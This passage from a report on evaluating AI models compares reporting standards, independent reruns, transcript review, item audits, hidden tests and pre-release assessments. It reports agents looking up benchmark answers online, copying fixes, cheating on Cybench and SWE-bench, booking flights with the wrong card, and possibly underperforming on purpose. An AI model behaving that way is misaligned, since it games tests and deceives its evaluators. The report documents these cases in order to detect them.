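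Most of the evidence goes to regulators. Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice send a full model report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material from it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover many errors of inference in claims that rule out a capability.

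Neither the code nor the California law requires a developer to publish the number of items, the number of runs or a confidence interval. Their publication rules also concern severe risks, so they give a reader little help in checking an ordinary coding score.

### Objections to reporting standards

Developers often write model reports under commercial deadlines, and extra documentation takes time. But they already know most of what the ten questions ask for, such as how many items they ran and at what effort level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a three-page template and says a common format should make reporting more efficient.

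Repeated runs and human baselines are expensive, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. The evaluator can largely decide based on the claim, since a claim of a narrow lead needs repeated runs and a claim of human-level performance needs a human baseline. A developer that can't afford the evidence its claim needs can make a more modest claim.

Some details of biological and chemical tests could help an attacker. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold these details from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that the body is competent and independent. Most of the ten questions can be answered without revealing such details, because the number of items in a test or the width of a confidence interval is of little use to an attacker.

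Publishing test items can also contaminate later models. Reed and colleagues recommend releasing one example, with any dangerous parts removed. Publishing one of the 33 questions in Anthropic's private set about biological weapons could change a later model's score by at most 3 points, and Anthropic could leave that question out of future scores.

A harder objection to answer is that developers may fill in a form without reasoning any better. STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests or conclusions, so a report could meet all 28 criteria and still be wrong. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats disclosed the details that undermined its reassuring summary. Disclosing them did not prevent the error, but it allowed Chan and Marcus to find it.

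For the same reason, the number of criteria a report meets is a poor measure of how far to trust it. One missing fact can undermine a claim that ten others might not affect. Applying the criteria also takes judgment. Reed and colleagues had a detailed rubric but still had to settle a small number of disagreements by majority vote.

The case for STREAM is based partly on precedents from other fields, including the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials and reproducibility checklists in machine learning. These precedents are only indirect evidence about AI developers, who publish their reports without a journal editor to enforce the rules. A more direct test could start with the audit by Reed and colleagues, which covers three reports published before STREAM. Applying the same criteria to the companies' 2026 reports would show whether disclosure has improved. To find out whether developers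 also draw better conclusions, someone would have to check their claims against the evidence, as Singh did for compressed models.

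## Independent reruns, transcript reading and audits of test items

Model A's developer could answer all ten questions in its report and still publish a wrong score, because it may not know that a hidden check is broken or that the model copied a fix. Finding such errors requires access to the model, the test items or the transcripts, which record what the model read, wrote and did in each attempt.

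### Rerunning a test

An independent evaluator takes the version of a model that customers can use, runs it on the same benchmark under documented settings and compares the result with the published score. If the two differ, the evaluator has to work out whether the model, the settings or the items changed.

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, where other models had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got around 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

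Part of the gap probably comes from changes to the model. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was smaller than the December version and had a different architecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, the December version scored 76% and the released version 41%, each at its own low compute setting. Training may explain some of that drop, because OpenAI had trained only the December version directly on ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

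The settings differed too. Gülen reports that OpenAI's research chief had linked the 25% to aggressive use of test-time compute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold.

The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's figure and 290 for Epoch AI's. Suppose the larger set kept all the earlier problems except ten that Epoch AI had published. A model that scored 25% on the first set solved 45 problems. Even if those included all ten that were removed, and the model failed all 120 added problems, it would still solve 35 of the 290, or 12%. The different problems could therefore explain nearly the whole gap only if the model could solve almost none of the added ones.

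Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The rerun is consistent with the lower score. It doesn't show that the higher one was false, only that customers shouldn't have expected 25% from the o3 they could buy. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each difference contributed, because that would require the December model.

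The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, but concluded from a wider set of tests that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

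| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Not public | 44% | 60% |

CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. But the results don't show why the model did worse on them. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, the model may have trained on public items, or CAISI's harness may have lowered its scores. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget.

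Reproducing at least one published score helps to rule out a faulty setup. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It also used the developer's prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The Decoder reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, found a 23-point difference between customer-service test scores obtained through its own interface and through standard ones.

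A rerun can still understate a model's ability. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems, connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved those eight. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness.

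Rerunning the same items also can't expose errors in the answer key, because the second run will score the same correct answers as wrong. It can't expose memorised items either, because memorisation will raise the second score as much as the first.

The cost of independent testing varies widely. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses, and the 12 runs cost about $359,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that tests agents in a common harness, ran 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt.

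The published score may also change before anyone reruns the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% later that day and 4.2% again the next evening. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The company attributed the edits to corrections and ordinary noise. Comparing archived copies takes little effort, but it can't establish which version is right.

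### Reading transcripts

A coding agent's transcripts are usually too long for people to read in full. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's transcripts total 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per attempt. Reviewers therefore describe what they are looking for, have an AI model search the transcripts for it, and check the flagged cases themselves. They should also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the model missed.

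At CAISI, several AI reviewers receive each transcript along with the official score and the intended solution. Each reviewer lists the messages that show any problem it finds and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. In its published results, NIST counts a problem as detected when the average confidence is at least 5.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used this kind of search on four of their nine benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one customer-service agent's software leaked test data, so they discarded that agent's results after paying for the runs.

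Transcripts can also reveal why a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from several evaluators:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
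- On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.
- Some models refused a task outright, and others stopped working on it without explanation. The graders counted both as failures.

Kirgis and colleagues studied an airline customer-service test and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered frontier agents' scores by nearly 50% when agents had to solve a task five times in a row.

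Estimates of how often agents cheat depend on the test. NIST found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while Jain found copied fixes in most of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro. Spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

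Automatic search helps find rare events in transcripts but produces false alarms. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 27 real cases and about 100 honest transcripts. A person can check 127 transcripts, but an evaluator who published the unchecked count would overstate cheating about fourfold.

Reading transcripts does not reveal every error. A model that has memorized a fix may write it down, which looks the same as solving the problem quickly. A model may also deliberately underperform without mentioning it, and many developers don't show outsiders their models' full reasoning.

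Having a model read the transcripts is fairly cheap. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues list, a single pass through their 2.5 billion tokens would have cost about $250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $37,500 with Claude Opus 4.1. Access is the bigger obstacle, because readers of a launch post usually can't see the runs behind its scores. Kirgis and colleagues note that the SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release transcripts.

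### Auditing items with software agents and with people

In an item audit, a reviewer looks for faults in the test by reading a task's description, hidden checks and reference solution and asking whether correct work could fail or incomplete work could pass. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software agents and people reviewed the same 286 suspicious tasks, so the two methods can be compared directly.

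The agents could run the tests, inspect the project's code and study models' failed attempts. They repeated each investigation several times before a researcher made the final decision. The five engineers on each task formed a first opinion from the task alone but could consult the automated analysis before choosing a label, so their review was not fully independent of the agents' review.

Of the 286 tasks, the agents and researcher judged 200 broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups must therefore have agreed that at least 163 tasks were broken (200 + 249 − 286), and at most 200. Including the tasks that neither group judged broken, their verdicts matched on between 57% and 83% of the 286 tasks.

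OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap in categories, which is how often the engineers' labels matched when the agents assigned a type of fault to a task. It is not the share of all faults that the agents found. Engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes a match more likely.

Engineers and agents disagreed more about some faults than others. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common choice was "tests check too little", while the agents assigned that fault to 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete work pass, which raises scores. An audit by agents alone might therefore find more of the faults that lower scores than of those that raise them, perhaps because the agents examined so many failed attempts.

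Human review costs much more than review by agents. Five opinions on each of 286 tasks required 1,430 reviews by experienced engineers. Agents can screen the whole benchmark and leave the difficult cases to people, as long as people also check some of the tasks the agents mark as sound.

OpenAI's audit did not include that last check, as nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks further. If engineers had examined 60 of them at random and found no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty tasks among the unflagged ones would have been 4.9%, or about 22 tasks.

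Even a perfect audit of the items wouldn't show whether a model had memorised them or had enough time to solve them.

### Hidden tests

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on unpublished data. Organisations can submit either a model to test or a dataset with a task. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics, then publishes the scores and their uncertainty. Developers can't train on the data because they don't see it.

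The programme started with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks in four phases, but hasn't set dates for the phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

Keeping test problems private protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, each worth about 2 percentage points of the score. The grader for one problem had rejected correct answers from five model configurations, and the other problem had an error in its wording. The set dates from July 2025, so the errors may have lasted about half a year. Publishing the problems might not have exposed the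 errors sooner, because Epoch AI also corrected an error in one of its public problems that month.

Outsiders also can't see who has access to a hidden test. Crouse notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the test can't support a fair comparison between OpenAI and companies that had no access.

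A test can also leak through use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the evaluator sends. Benchmark makers can reduce these problems by publishing a few sample items, letting independent experts inspect the rest in confidence, and regularly replacing items that have passed through a developer's servers. The main ongoing work is writing new items.

### Outside review before release

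Evaluators sometimes test a model before its developer releases it, when the findings can still affect the decision. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3 available as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. A developer can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, after the online release but four days before the planned deadline for the weights.

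The evaluators could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. One they could run was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The evaluators gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, five attempts would produce no success 59% of the time, so evaluators who ran only five might well have reported that the model couldn't complete the attack. Even with ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 2% to 40%.

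The assessment includes no response from Moonshot, so readers can't tell whether the company disagreed. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published after that model's release, is more informative because it compares the developer's claims with CAISI's findings. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished coding test.

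A review before release can miss abilities that appear later, when users build better tools or train the model further. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that Kimi K3 could attack a well-protected company.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for early access. METR lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies have provided access and free tokens. The audit by Staufer and colleagues includes seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Three of these gave some information about access or resources, and none described how the evaluators were selected or paid.

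### Comparison with academic peer review

Peer review of scientific papers is more independent than early testing of AI models. A journal editor chooses the reviewers and can reject a paper if its conclusions go beyond its evidence, while an AI developer usually chooses who tests its model early and can release the model whatever they find. Peer reviewers also examine the wording of a paper's conclusions along with the data behind them.

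However, peer reviewers usually read a manuscript without running the model or checking each test item. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmark papers from leading peer-reviewed conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Peer review can also be too slow for claims about current models. The *PLOS One* paper that compared doctoral students with generative AI appeared in April 2026 but tested only a model from 2024. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

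### Which errors each practice catches

Nobody has measured how often each practice catches each error, so the marks in the table are judgments. They apply to competent reviewers who have the access they need. Marks of "C" are based on at least one documented case, and marks of "R" on reasoning alone.

| Error | Rerun | Transcript reading | Item audit | Hidden test | Outside review before release | Peer review |
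|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few items | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (C) |
| Neglect of run-to-run variation | Usually (C) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (C) | Missed (C) |
| Selective settings or results | Usually (C) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) | Sometimes (R) |
| Contamination | Missed (R) | Sometimes (C) | Missed (R) | Usually (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) |
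| Faulty grading | Missed (C) | Sometimes (C) | Usually (C) | Missed (C) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) |
| Weak elicitation | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (C) | Missed (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) |
| Reading a score as a broad ability | Missed (R) | Sometimes (C) | Sometimes (R) | Missed (R) | Sometimes (C) | Missed (C) |
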